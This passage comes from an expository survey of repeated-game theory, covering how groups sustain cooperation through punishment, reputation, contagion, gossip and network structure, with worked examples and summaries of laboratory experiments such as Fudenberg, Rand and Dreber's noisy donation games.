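Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that when this ratio is very large, players in any Nash equilibrium act almost as if there were no future, in the sense that the average player could gain very little by deviating in a single round. A game with continuation probability δ lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the inverse of the ratio, K/((1 − δ)N), is the number of bits per player that the group receives over the expected life of the game. With 1,000 players and δ = 0.99, this is 0.1 bits per player if the signal carries one bit in each round, and 100 if it carries one bit about every player in each round.

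A market price, the pollution level of a shared lake or the output of a team carries roughly the same amount of information however many people contribute to it, so the patience needed to sustain cooperation grows in proportion to the size of the group. Ratings of individual sellers avoid this problem because the number of ratings grows with the number of sellers. Random matching, where each player sees its own partner's action, also avoids it, but the information is then spread among the players.

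The bound describes how the requirements grow, but it is too loose to test a particular group. An equilibrium can deter an average gain from defecting of at most a constant times √(δK/((1 − δ)N)), and at 5% noise that constant is more than 20 times the range of the payoffs. The result also assumes that slips are independent across players. It applies to the average player, not to each one, so if only one seller is tempted to cheat, a single signal about that seller can keep it honest however many buyers there are.

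### Collective and individual punishment

David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not, because each of the two would see that his own failure meant abandoning the project. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that threatening to abandon the whole project disciplines a large group very poorly. If all players' future payoffs rise and fall together, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow almost exponentially with N, even if everybody sees every outcome.

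The reason is that the threshold affects both the pivot probability and the rate of false alarms. Setting it near the average number of slips maximises the pivot probability, but then the group punishes itself in about half of all rounds and cooperation is soon worth nothing. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but to keep the losses from them below the value of cooperation, the group has to set it so far above the average that one more defection almost never triggers punishment. The punishment must then be enormous to deter defection.

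In a version of the running example, each contribution costs the contributor 1 and produces 2, split equally among the group. Players slip 5% of the time, and the only punishment is that everyone stops contributing for good. This threat can work in a group of 100 if the players expect the game to last somewhat more than 300 rounds, but in a group of 1,000 they would have to expect several trillion rounds.

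Now suppose the group of 1,000 inspects ten random members each round and can exclude anyone it finds defecting. A defector has a 1% chance of being inspected, so a loss of 100 from exclusion cancels the gain of 1 from defecting. The threat works if the game is likely to last about 110 rounds, and penalties for accidental defections reduce each member's payoff by only about 0.05 per round. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random inspection does nearly as well as any scheme could with the same amount of information. It can sustain the folk theorem's outcomes when (1 − δ)N log(N)/K is small, a condition that differs from their bound only by the factor log(N).

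The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers organises more than 7,000 producers and monitors their individual sales. It can impound the syrup of those who break its rules, fine them and eventually seize their farms. The federation has government backing, so it illustrates targeted punishment better than it illustrates cooperation among equals.

### Experiments with noisy moves

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people cope with errors in two-player games. Their 384 subjects played repeated donation games with δ = 7/8. In most treatments, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8 or 1/16. Subjects learned when it had reversed their own move, but saw only the move their partner ended up making, not the one the partner had chosen.

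The table gives results, in percent, from the last four games of each session. Lenient strategies do not retaliate after a single defection, and their share is a statistical estimate. The last column shows how often subjects who had begun to retaliate returned to cooperation in the next round.

| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Lenient strategies | Return to cooperation |
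|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54 | 32 | 18 | 15 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 75 | 49 | 62 | 18 |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79 | 61 | 60 | 33 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76 | 59 | 63 | 32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87 | 82 | 82 | 47 |
| 4 | 0 | 83 | 78 | 40 | 19 |

Constant defection is the only equilibrium at b/c = 1.5, and cooperation was much lower there than at the higher ratios. Risk dominance, which predicts behavior well in games without errors, was less accurate in this experiment. Fudenberg and colleagues adapted it to noisy games by comparing tit-for-tat with constant defection. The adapted criterion favored cooperation at b/c = 2.5 but not at 2, yet cooperation increased most between 1.5 and 2.

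An error rate of 1/8 reduced cooperation, but a rate of 1/16 did not. Subjects were also more lenient at the lower rate, which surprised the experimenters. Many subjects said afterwards that they had assumed a partner's first defection was an error. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classes it as successful.

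The treatment with b/c = 2 matches the running example. An estimated 28% of its 52 subjects used a version of grim trigger that waits for three consecutive rounds containing a defection before retaliating, and 18% used a version that waits for two. Another 17% always defected, and only 6% used tit-for-tat. Waiting makes sense at this error rate because, when both players intend to cooperate, the computer reverses at least one move in 23% of rounds. Ordinary grim trigger would therefore end cooperation after about four rounds on average. But the games lasted only about eight rounds, so it is hard to distinguish permanent retaliation from long but temporary retaliation.

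At higher values of b/c, more subjects combined leniency with forgiveness. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, accounted for an estimated 17% of subjects at b/c = 2.5 and 20% at 4 when the error rate was 1/8. It is not an equilibrium in any of the treatments, because a partner can exploit it by defecting in every other round. The version of lenient grim trigger that waits for two rounds of defection is an equilibrium at b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/8. A player could defect once against it and lose nothing if there were no errors, but when errors are possible, one accidental defection could then end cooperation permanently, and this risk is enough to deter the deliberate defection.

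## Reputation as a belief about what kind of player one faces

When two strategic players know which round is last, they defect in every round, but only if each is sure that the other is strategic, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that if there is even a small chance that one player simply plays tit-for-tat, the players defect in only a limited number of rounds, however long the game is.

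In their model, player B thinks there is a small probability μ that player A can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise A is an ordinary strategic player. A knows which it is, and both know that B is strategic. Neither discounts the future, so each adds up its payoffs.

### Why imitation pays early and not late

The incentives are easiest to see by working backward from the end of the running example. In the last round, any strategic player defects.

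With two rounds left, a strategic A defects as well, because B will defect in the last round whatever A does. B has more reason to cooperate, because if A plays tit-for-tat, B gets 1 now and 2 in the last round, when B defects while A returns B's earlier cooperation. If A is strategic, B loses 1 by cooperating. B's expected total from cooperating now is 4μ − 1, compared with 2μ from defecting in both rounds, so B cooperates only if μ is at least 1/2.

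Suppose three rounds remain and B trusts A enough to cooperate. If a strategic A defects now, it earns 2 but reveals that it is strategic, and B defects from then on. If A cooperates now and defects in the next round, while B still trusts it, it earns 1 and then 2, for a total of 3. Imitating a reciprocator benefits a strategic A only while there is a later round in which to exploit B's trust.

If μ is below 1/2, B's confidence has to grow before the end. In one equilibrium of the running example, a strategic A begins to defect with some probability as the end approaches. When A cooperates anyway, B becomes more confident that A is a reciprocator, since a strategic player might have defected. The minimum μ at which B cooperates halves with every two additional rounds:

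| Rounds left | Minimum μ for B to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 6 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 6.25% |
| 14 | 0.8% |

In a game of 100 rounds with μ = 10%, both players always cooperate in the first 92 rounds. With eight rounds left, a strategic A cooperates with probability 78%, and B's belief rises to 12.5% if A cooperates. After that, both players sometimes randomise, and a strategic A defects by the time two rounds are left. If μ is only 1%, cooperation is still certain in the first 86 rounds.

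### The general proof

Kreps and colleagues did not solve for play near the end, which is very complex in general. They proved that the complicated part cannot last long. With the payoffs of the running example, the argument goes as follows:

1. Once it is common knowledge that A is strategic, backward induction applies and both players earn 0 from then on.
2. If B has just defected, a strategic A defects too. A tit-for-tat player could not cooperate at this point, so cooperating would reveal A's type as well as cost it payoff.
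3. With n rounds left, B can secure at least μn − 1 if it has just cooperated. It does so by cooperating until A defects and defecting from then on. If B has just defected, it must first spend a round winning back a tit-for-tat player, so it can secure only μ(n − 1) − 2.
4. If a strategic A plays tit-for-tat, its total stays within 3 of B's, because it answers every defection but possibly the last. A can therefore secure at least μ(n − 1) − 5.
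5. Defecting on a cooperative B earns A at most 2 in total. Cooperating earns at least −1 now and μ(n − 2) − 5 later, which is more if n exceeds 8/μ + 2.

At μ = 10%, a strategic A therefore imitates tit-for-tat while more than 82 rounds remain, in every sequential equilibrium. B gains nothing by repeatedly defecting on a partner who behaves this way, so the number of rounds with a defection is bounded regardless of the game's length. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose. In the equilibrium above, A is certain to imitate tit-for-tat until only eight rounds remain.

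Reputation can sustain cooperation even when A does not deceive B. If B knows that A is strategic but A is not sure that B knows, A plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B acts as if deceived because this gives B a higher payoff than exposing A would. The same holds if the doubt is about a further level of knowledge, for example if B is unsure whether A knows that B knows.

The type of player B thinks A might be matters more than how likely B thinks that type is. A would gain nothing by imitating someone who always cooperates, because B would exploit such a player. Kreps and colleagues also considered the possibility that a player enjoys mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to cheating. If only one player might have this preference, constant defection remains the only equilibrium. If both might, cooperating until the last few rounds is an equilibrium, but there are other equilibria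 without lasting cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that, with suitably chosen unlikely types, a long finite game can support almost any payoffs the folk theorem allows. The model explains how players can cooperate even when they know which round is the last, but it predicts cooperation only if they think tit-for-tat is the most likely alternative to strategic play.

### One patient player and many short-lived opponents

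In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine used commitment types to put a lower bound on the payoff of a long-lived player who faces a new opponent in every round. If there is some chance that this player is committed to a particular action, a sufficiently patient player earns at least about as much in every Nash equilibrium as it could by publicly committing to that action. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) take this result as their starting point in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*.

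In one example, a firm decides in each round whether to do good work while a new customer decides whether to buy. Good work costs the firm 1, and a sale brings it 2. The customer gains 1 from buying good work and loses 1 from buying bad work. Everybody learns the quality afterwards, and customers initially think there is a 1% chance that the firm always does good work.

A customer who stays away must think that good work is at most 50% likely. If the firm does good work anyway, the probability that it is the committed type at least doubles. If that probability starts at 1%, six doublings raise it to 64%, and every later customer buys. A strategic firm that always does good work therefore loses at most six sales. More generally, suppose opponents respond as desired whenever they think an action is more than η likely. If a player always takes that action, opponents fail to respond as desired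 at most ln μ/ln η times, where μ is the initial probability of the committed type.

In the worst case, the firm loses 1 in each of the first six rounds and then earns 1 per round. Its payoff is 2δ⁶ − 1, which is 0.06 at δ = 0.9, 0.88 at δ = 0.99 and 0.99 at δ = 0.999. Without the committed type, there would also be an equilibrium in which the firm always does bad work and nobody buys. If the firm is patient, a 1% chance that it is the committed type rules out this equilibrium.

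The bound favors the patient player, and it leads to honest trade here only because the firm profits from being trusted. By the same argument, a chain store can keep competitors out with threats of price wars. In a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner in every round, the partner defects whatever it believes, so the bound guarantees a payoff of only 0.

The result depends on an asymmetry between the players. No customer would refuse good work to influence the firm's later behavior, because the customer will not be there to benefit.

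### When the opponent is equally patient

A patient opponent may reject a good offer today, giving up short-term payoff to test whether a player will carry out its threats or promises (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2014, *Reputation in Repeated Moral Hazard Games*). If the test lasts long enough, passing it is not worthwhile for the player.

Klaus Schmidt showed in 1993 that Fudenberg and Levine's bound can still hold against a long-lived opponent if the opponent is much less patient and the players' interests conflict. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* establishes a lower bound for games with discounting more generally, but it is usually weaker than Fudenberg and Levine's.

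With equal patience, the guarantee can fail even when the players want the same thing. In an example that Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas published in 1997, A and B each choose a good or a bad option at the same moment. Both earn 1 if both choose the good option, and 0 otherwise. There is a small chance that A is committed to the good option. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 5*, sets out an equilibrium in which both nevertheless earn very little:

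- For N rounds, B chooses the bad option. A strategic A usually chooses the good one but sometimes chooses the bad one, which reveals that it is strategic.
- If A reveals itself while B is choosing the bad option, the players move to an arrangement worth less than 1 to each. It is worth less the earlier A reveals itself, so that A is indifferent between revealing itself and holding out.
- If B chooses the good option in the very round in which A reveals itself, both earn 0 forever.
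- If A chooses the good option in all N rounds, both choose it from then on.

The third rule deters B from choosing the good option, because a permanent punishment would hurt a patient player so much that even a small chance of it is enough. But if A rarely reveals itself, each good choice by A is only weak evidence of commitment, so B learns very slowly. With δ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of commitment, the test can last 171 rounds, and the players average about 0.18 instead of 1. In any round, B thinks A is at most about 5% likely to reveal itself. Greater patience does not help A, because the test can lengthen in proportion.

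Pei points out that this equilibrium disappears if A might also be a type that randomises between the options, or if the players can renegotiate. Equally patient players may therefore still be able to build reputations, but the example shows that they are not guaranteed to.

In 2000, Jimmy Chan extended the negative result to nearly all games with simultaneous moves. Even if there is a small chance that one player always takes the same action, equally patient players can still sustain any payoff for that player that the folk theorem allows, except in two special classes of games that do not include the prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, the most A could earn without pushing B below its minmax payoff is 1.5. A cannot secure this by repeating one action, because B's best reply is always to defect, which gives A 0 if A always defects and −1 if A always cooperates.

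Kreps and colleagues' result holds for equally patient players because their game has a known end. In that game, a player who reveals that it has been imitating another type can expect only mutual defection afterward. In a game without a last round, the players can reward such a revelation, which removes the pressure to keep imitating.

### Where reputation still works between equals

One of Chan's exceptions covers games in which a player has an action that is best whatever the opponent does and that also leads the opponent to respond in the way the player likes most. The player then has no reason to reveal what kind of player it is by doing anything else.

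The other exception is a game of strictly conflicting interests, in which one player can commit to an action that gives it the highest payoff it could hope for and leaves its opponent with the minmax payoff. In an example from Cripps and colleagues, a competitor decides whether to enter an established firm's market. If the competitor stays out, the firm earns 2 and the competitor earns 0. If the competitor enters, the firm can share the market, which gives each of them 1, or fight, which gives the firm 0 and the competitor −1. If there is some chance that the firm is a type that always fights, and other unusual types are sufficiently unlikely, a patient firm earns close to 2 in every Nash equilibrium.

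The competitor cannot test the firm for long because no later reward would make up for its losses. A firm that is about to establish its reputation will give in only if it still expects to earn nearly 2 per round afterwards, which leaves almost nothing for the competitor. The competitor therefore enters only if it thinks the firm is reasonably likely to give in at once, so each fight is strong evidence that the firm is committed. The number of fights has a limit that does not grow with the players' patience. This result entirely favors the firm, and it requires that only the firm's type be in doubt.

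Reputation can do more for cooperation if the players move in turn. Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, studied a version of the common-interest game in which B chooses first and A sees the choice. To punish B for choosing the good option, A would have to give up both an immediate payoff of 1 and its reputation. If A is strategic, it will not do this, so B need not fear punishment. If A is patient enough, it earns close to 1 in every perfect equilibrium, and B does too because their interests coincide.

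When interests differ, the same theorem implies that the player with the reputation gets its preferred outcome. Suppose two agents must choose between two standards, and each earns 2 if they agree on the one it prefers, 1 if they agree on the other, and 0 if they don't agree. If only one of them might be stubborn, that agent gets close to 2. If both might be, they fight a war of attrition in which each earns 0 until one gives in and accepts 1. For agents of equal standing, it is more natural to assume that both might be stubborn, in which case a reputation for stubbornness delays agreement.

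Noise can also restore the guarantee. In Atakan and Ekmekci's 2014 paper, B sees A's actions perfectly but A sees only a noisy signal of B's. In one example, an employer (A) chooses whether to offer good terms and a worker (B) chooses whether to work hard. If the employer offers good terms, hard work gives the employer 3 and the worker 1, while shirking gives the employer 0 and the worker 2. If the employer withdraws the terms, both get 0. A patient employer can secure close to 3 if the worker thinks it might be committed to a particular scheme of reviews. Under this scheme, the employer offers good terms for a fixed period, withdraws them for twice as long if the results are poor, and gradually makes the reviews more accurate.

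Atakan and Ekmekci (2009) argue in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation* that noise helps because it creates situations that the opponent could otherwise avoid. In a game between an employer and a worker, poor signals occasionally trigger a punishment even if the worker never shirks, so the worker learns how the employer reacts to good and bad results. The employer gets its favorite outcome, and the worker also does better than if cooperation broke down.

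These results for sequential moves and noisy signals do not cover the prisoner's dilemma either. They require that the informed player can secure its best outcome by repeating a single action, or that this outcome gives the opponent more than its minmax payoff. In the running example, A's best outcome gives A 1.5 and B 0, which is B's minmax payoff.

### Why reputations for type fade

Noise about the actions of the player with the reputation has the opposite effect. Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that when others see a strategic player's actions imperfectly, the player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behavior that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew its type. Its opponents eventually work out that it is strategic.

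Suppose customers of the firm described earlier see only whether its product breaks, which happens 10% of the time after good work and 50% of the time after bad work. They are 99% sure that the firm is committed to good work, and they expect a strategic firm to do bad work. One breakdown lowers their confidence only to about 95%, so the firm can save the cost of good work once at little risk to its reputation. But if it does bad work in every round, their confidence falls to about 50% after roughly nine rounds.

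The proof shows that customers cannot stay uncertain forever. If they did, their belief would have to settle at some level, which can happen only if new signals no longer help them tell the two types apart. They would then have to expect a strategic firm to behave just like a committed one. But then a breakdown would not reduce their trust, so a strategic firm would have no reason to do good work.

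A patient player can still earn high payoffs when its reputation eventually fades, because the reputation may last so long that the later rounds count for little. A firm's reputation need not fade if customers see quality directly, because a single piece of bad work would then expose the firm. Once a reputation has faded, cooperation has to rest on retaliation or records, which work without doubt about a player's type. That doubt can return if the firm could change hands without its customers noticing.

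### Experiments with a known last round

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly. Some subjects played 20 ten-round games, with the same partner throughout each game, and others played 200 single-round games. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the reputation model predicted behavior well. As subjects in the ten-round games gained experience, they also waited longer in each game before defecting, although one might expect experience to teach them backward induction and so lead them to defect earlier.

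Other experiments had found the opposite trend. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed data on 340 subjects from five experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's. Average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight.

Embrey and colleagues then ran an experiment with two sets of payoffs and two game lengths. Each subject played 20 or 30 games under the same conditions, with a new partner for each game. Like Dal Bó and Fréchette, they measured the risk of cooperating by how confident a player must be that its partner will use grim trigger before choosing grim trigger itself. In a game of H rounds, the confidence required is ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g).

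| g | ℓ | Rounds | Confidence required | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 | 85% | Fell with experience |
| 1 | 1.42 | 4 | 41% | Mostly 40–60% |
| 2.5 | 2.83 | 8 | 39% | Mostly 40–60% |
| 1 | 1.42 | 8 | 19% | Rose to almost 90% |

The two treatments in the middle rows required nearly the same confidence, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, even though one game was twice as long. This suggests that people cooperate more in longer games because they can gain more from cooperating, not because they find it hard to reason back through more rounds.

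Subjects gradually learned to cooperate until some planned round and defect from then on, which explains the conflicting trends. Beginners often defect early and then return to cooperation, so cooperation in the early rounds increases at first as they learn to follow a plan. Once subjects have such a plan, they slowly start to defect earlier in later games, as backward induction suggests. In the eight-round games with the milder payoffs, cooperation dropped off after six rounds at first and after four or five in later games, but first-round cooperation had not begun to fall by the thirtieth game. Simulations based on estimates of how the subjects learned suggest that some cooperation could survive much longer.

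The reputation model predicts early cooperation followed by defection near the end, but Embrey and colleagues did not design their experiment to distinguish it from other explanations for this pattern, such as altruism or limited foresight. They cite two studies that separated strategic motives from reciprocity and found that strategic motives mattered more. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects directly what they expected their partners to do in games with and without a known last round. The answers were generally accurate, and subjects expected behavior to develop differently in the two kinds of game. Subjects also differed considerably in the strategies they thought their partners were using.

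## Punishment by strangers when no records are kept

Retaliation by the victim alone is too weak when the same two players rarely meet again. Suppose N players with δ = 0.99 play the running example and draw new partners at random in every round. They recognise each other, and each defects only on players who have defected on it before. Two particular players meet in one round out of N − 1 on average, so their future meetings have a total weight of

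δ/(1 − δ) × 1/(N − 1) = 99/(N − 1).

Each of these meetings is worth 1 if the two players are on good terms. Cheating gains 1, so the threat deters cheating in groups of up to 100. In a group of 1,000, the cheater loses only about 0.1.

Larger groups therefore need players to punish cheats who have not wronged them. Without records, these players don't know whom to punish, and the simplest solution is to punish everyone.

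### Contagion

Under a contagion strategy, a player cooperates until it sees a defection and then defects on every later partner. Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that this threat can sustain cooperation even if players know only their own experience and cannot recognise their partners.

Defection spreads quickly from a single defector. In a group of 1,000, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, because they almost always meet cooperators. About 40% of the players defect in the tenth round and 98% in the thirteenth. Doubling the group size delays this by only about one round.

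At δ = 0.99, a player who starts defecting in this group gains about 8 in total over the first ten rounds, while most partners still cooperate, and loses about 90 after that. Cheating is unprofitable if δ is at least about 0.93. In general, contagion deters cheating if (1 − δ) log N is small, as Wolitzky notes, whereas retaliation within pairs deters it only if (1 − δ)N is small.

However, the victim of a defection may prefer not to pass it on. Suppose a player in this group meets the first defector and considers cooperating for one more round before defecting. The round after that would have three defectors instead of four, which would delay the collapse by about 0.4 rounds. In the running example, the delay is worth about 0.75 to the victim, less than the cost of 1 for helping once more, so the victim defects immediately. But if the benefit of receiving help is 4 instead of 2, the delay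 is worth about 1.5, so the victim would rather keep cooperating and contagion is no longer a credible threat.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem by making the punishment milder. The more players already defect, the less cooperation is left to preserve. So if the punishment is only just severe enough to deter a player from defecting first, a player who encounters defection that is already spreading will prefer to join in.

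Players can achieve this by resuming cooperation whenever a public random draw takes a certain value. They can also divide the rounds into separate games by date. If each round is a day and each weekday is its own game, a defection on a Monday spoils only Mondays. The discount factor from one Monday to the next is 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. In the example with a benefit of 4, delaying the collapse is then worth only about 0.9, so the victim passes the defection on. Cheating remains unprofitable because this example requires a discount factor of only about 0.86. Jindani (2019) recounts in *Community enforcement using modal actions* that Ellison imagined players who cheat on every third Friday and cooperate on all other days.

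Kandori thought contagion was too fragile to be common, because one mistake can end cooperation for everyone. Ellison's version survives rare mistakes, since each wave of defection does limited damage. But mistakes must be rare across the whole group. If 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, an average round has ten mistakes.

Contagion is also harder to use outside the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose buyers and sellers meet at random, and a buyer receives bad work in the first round. The buyer has no reason to stop buying, because he should conclude that the other sellers are probably still honest. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, deal with this by starting with a trust-building phase in which defection has no immediate consequences. A player who sees bad work after this phase can believe that defection began long ago and that many others have already stopped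 cooperating.

### A folk theorem for anonymous players

Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games With Anonymous Random Matching* that the folk theorem still holds when players are anonymous and meet at random, under the same condition on the dimensions of the feasible set as before. The players need no records, communication or public random draws.

Anonymity restricts which payoffs are feasible. One player can always defect while everyone else cooperates, but the others cannot defect against that player alone because they do not recognise it.

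The proof gives players different roles so that the group can learn something about individuals without seeing who they are. It therefore does not rely on punishing everyone for one player's defection. Suppose the strategies require player 1 to defect for a long block of rounds and everyone else to cooperate. If player 2 also defects, the others can detect it because they meet defection more often. The strategies resemble those for private monitoring, in which players do not need to work out what others have seen. They are much more complicated than contagion, and the theorem does not show how players would come to agree on them.

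### A small share of players who always defect

All of these results assume that every player is strategic. Ellison had warned that contagion would fail if a single "crazy" player always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, showed that the problem is not limited to contagion. If each player has the same small, independent chance of being someone who always defects, average payoffs in a large anonymous group are close to those of mutual defection in every Nash equilibrium, however patient the players are.

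In the proof, a strategic player imitates an unconditional defector. If the group already contains n such defectors, it behaves exactly as if it contained n + 1. In a large group, these two numbers are almost equally likely, so one imitator hardly changes what the others can expect to see. The group therefore cannot react strongly to the imitator without reacting just as strongly to ordinary variation in the number of defectors.

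To deter strategic players from imitating defectors, each additional defector would have to reduce strategic players' payoffs sharply. In the running example, an unconditional defector earns at least twice as much as a strategic player in the same group. A strategic player who knew the number of defectors would therefore cooperate only if one more defector cut strategic players' payoffs at least in half. Those payoffs could be at most 1 with no defectors, 1/2 with one and 1/4 with two. An equilibrium only has to deter imitation on average over all the numbers of defectors that players think possible, but this does not weaken the requirement much.

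An earlier version, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), shows that in the running example, the average payoff of strategic players is at most twice the probability of the most likely number of defectors among the others. If 1% of players always defect, this limit is about 0.25 in a group of 1,000, 0.08 in one of 10,000 and 0.03 in one of 100,000.

The obstacle is uncertainty about the number of defectors. If everyone knew that exactly ten of 1,000 players always defect, a strategic player who imitated them would raise the number to eleven, and patient players could eventually detect and punish the extra defector. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that strategic players could then earn about 0.98 in the running example, but they do not prove it.

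Better information about past actions does not help by itself either. The theorem holds even if everyone sees every action, as long as players must choose a move without knowing whom they face. They may know who defected but cannot direct the punishment at that player.

Dividing the population into smaller groups helps because a small group may contain no defectors, but players then give up dealings with everyone outside their group. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate the best group size for very patient players who use contagion, assuming that opportunities to cooperate grow in proportion to group size. This size is about one divided by the share of defectors, or 100 players if that share is 1%. Even at this size, a group has only a 37% chance of containing no defectors.

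### Recognising partners is not enough

Players who recognise their partners can punish individuals. When each pair meets often, players can retaliate within pairs, and a few unconditional defectors don't harm the other relationships. But in *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021), cooperation still disappears as (1 − δ)N grows without limit, because each pair then meets too rarely for retaliation to matter.

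Punishing the whole group fails for the same reason as before, so players have to keep track of individuals. As with public signals in large groups, this takes a number of bits proportional to N. A player learns only one bit per round, whether its current partner cooperated, so the punishment comes too late. At δ = 0.99, a loss of 1 that arrives after 1,000 rounds has a present value of about 0.00004.

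This result describes a limit and has little bearing on groups of moderate size. In the running example, with δ = 0.99 and 1% unconditional defectors, the bound in the proof restricts payoffs only when there are more than roughly 200,000 players.

Giving players a fixed number of additional bits of information each round does not change the conclusion, unless those bits are about the player they are about to meet, which is the information a centrally kept record provides.

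### Gossip

Players can overcome the shortage of information by talking about third parties. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's simplest version, each player keeps a blacklist of those it believes have defected on a strategic player. Before choosing their moves, partners exchange blacklists and update their own. Each then defects only if its partner is on its own updated list.

Gossip spreads news about a cheat almost as fast as contagion spreads defection. In a group of 1,000, the news reaches most players within about a dozen rounds, even if the cheat never mentions it. The advantage of gossip is that players learn who defected, so the cheat loses nearly everyone's cooperation while the other players continue to cooperate among themselves.

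In this equilibrium, players are indifferent between lying and telling the truth about their blacklists, because their reports affect only how others treat the people on the list. The strategies also form only an approximate equilibrium, because in the unlikely event that nearly everyone is an unconditional defector, two strategic players may meet so rarely that they would rather cheat each other. Players may worry about this event even when it has not happened, since each has to consider what others believe about the number of defectors.

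Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct an exact equilibrium, in which players cooperate only after learning that enough others are strategic. A player who fails to learn this can defect without being punished, because the others can later work out what that player had seen. Cooperation is possible whenever (1 − δ) log N is small enough, the same condition as for contagion without unconditional defectors. This condition is nearly the weakest possible, because when players meet in pairs, news of a defection can reach at most 2ᵗ players in t rounds.

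Neither construction guarantees that strategic players would still want to follow it if the unconditional defectors said whatever would do the most damage.

Jindani proposes another way to identify cheats, for communities whose members deal with several partners in each round. A player's refusal to help somebody counts as an offense if everyone else helps that person, and as a punishment if the others refuse too. Players therefore need to know only whether a partner recently acted differently from most of those in the same position. In Jindani's prisoner's dilemma example, they need to look back only one round. The approach still works when some players choose at random, but somebody has to pass on what partners did and what most others did.

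### How the network matters

Most people deal mainly with a limited set of partners. The pattern of who deals with whom determines how quickly a cheat's other partners hear about a defection, and therefore how much the cheat stands to lose.

Wolitzky analysed this in a 2013 paper, which his survey summarises. Players choose how much effort to make for the others, and each sees only what its neighbours do. Contagion, in which players stop cooperating after they see a neighbour stop, sustains the highest level of effort possible in any equilibrium. At that level, the burden of each player's effort equals the discounted benefits it would lose if it stopped making that effort and its neighbours stopped cooperating, then their neighbours, and so on.

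Suppose three people each make an effort a, which costs the person making it a and gives each of the other two a benefit of √a. The efficient effort is 1. With a discount factor of δ = 0.4, they can sustain 0.64 each if everyone sees everyone else. If they form a line, in which the two people at the ends see only the person in the middle, the middle person can sustain about 0.49 and the other two about 0.38 each. Effort is lower in the line because news of a defection at one end takes an extra round to reach the other.

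S. Nageeb Ali and David Miller showed in 2013 that when each person can have only a limited number of partners, the best networks are cliques, in which everyone deals with everyone else. Their result applies to equilibria where the level of cooperation stays constant. In a clique, a cheat's other partners are also the victim's partners, so they soon find out what happened.

Cliques also limit the damage from a dispute. Matthew Jackson, Tomas Rodriguez-Barraquer and Xu Tan studied people who do favors for their friends. Suppose refusing a favor is worth losing one friendship but not two. In a triangle of friends, someone who refuses a favor loses that friend. The person then has only one friendship left to lose, so the third friend can no longer trust them to do favors, and that friendship ends too. The prospect of losing both friendships deters the refusal, and nobody outside the triangle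 loses a friend. In survey data from Indian villages, most pairs of friends had at least one friend in common.

Third parties may not want to punish a cheat who can pay them to stay friends, though. In Karlan and colleagues' model of lending in Lima, a borrower who defaults can compensate a mutual friend for losing the lender's friendship. If the borrower's friendship with this intermediary is worth 5 and the intermediary's friendship with the lender is worth 1, the intermediary can vouch for a loan of only 1. A chain of friends can therefore secure a loan no larger than the value of its weakest friendship. Wolitzky reports that survey data from two Lima shantytowns largely supported this prediction.

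### Why permanent ostracism discourages honest reports

A network passes on news only if its members want to report it. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show that a victim may prefer cheating someone else to reporting what happened. Under permanent ostracism, this temptation is so strong that no two partners can sustain more cooperation than they could on their own.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all deal with each other. Cheating a partner gains 1.5, and the future of each relationship is worth 1. Bob normally has 2 to lose, so Carol can trust him. Then Ann cheats Bob. If the penalty is permanent exclusion, Bob's relationship with Ann is now worth nothing, and he has only 1 to lose. If he tells Carol what happened, she will trust him less. If he says nothing, she will trust him as before, and he can gain 1.5 by cheating her.

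Now suppose Ann can return after a period of exclusion, and the prospect of dealing with her again is worth 0.7 to Bob. He then has 1.7 to lose and no longer gains by cheating Carol, so he can report the offense and keep Carol's trust. In this example, forgiveness softens Ann's penalty but preserves Bob's reason to be honest. The exclusion must still last long enough to deter Ann.

The *Ostracism and Forgiveness Online Appendix* (Ali and Miller, 2016) proves that permanent ostracism is efficient when communication is mechanical, meaning that news travels automatically. It also gives a discrete-time example in which permanent ostracism does better than retaliation within pairs, so the negative result depends on some details of the model.

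The structure of the network can also protect against players who withhold news. Some folk theorems for networks require that the remaining players stay connected if any one player is removed, so no single player can prevent news from reaching the rest.

### Experiments with strangers

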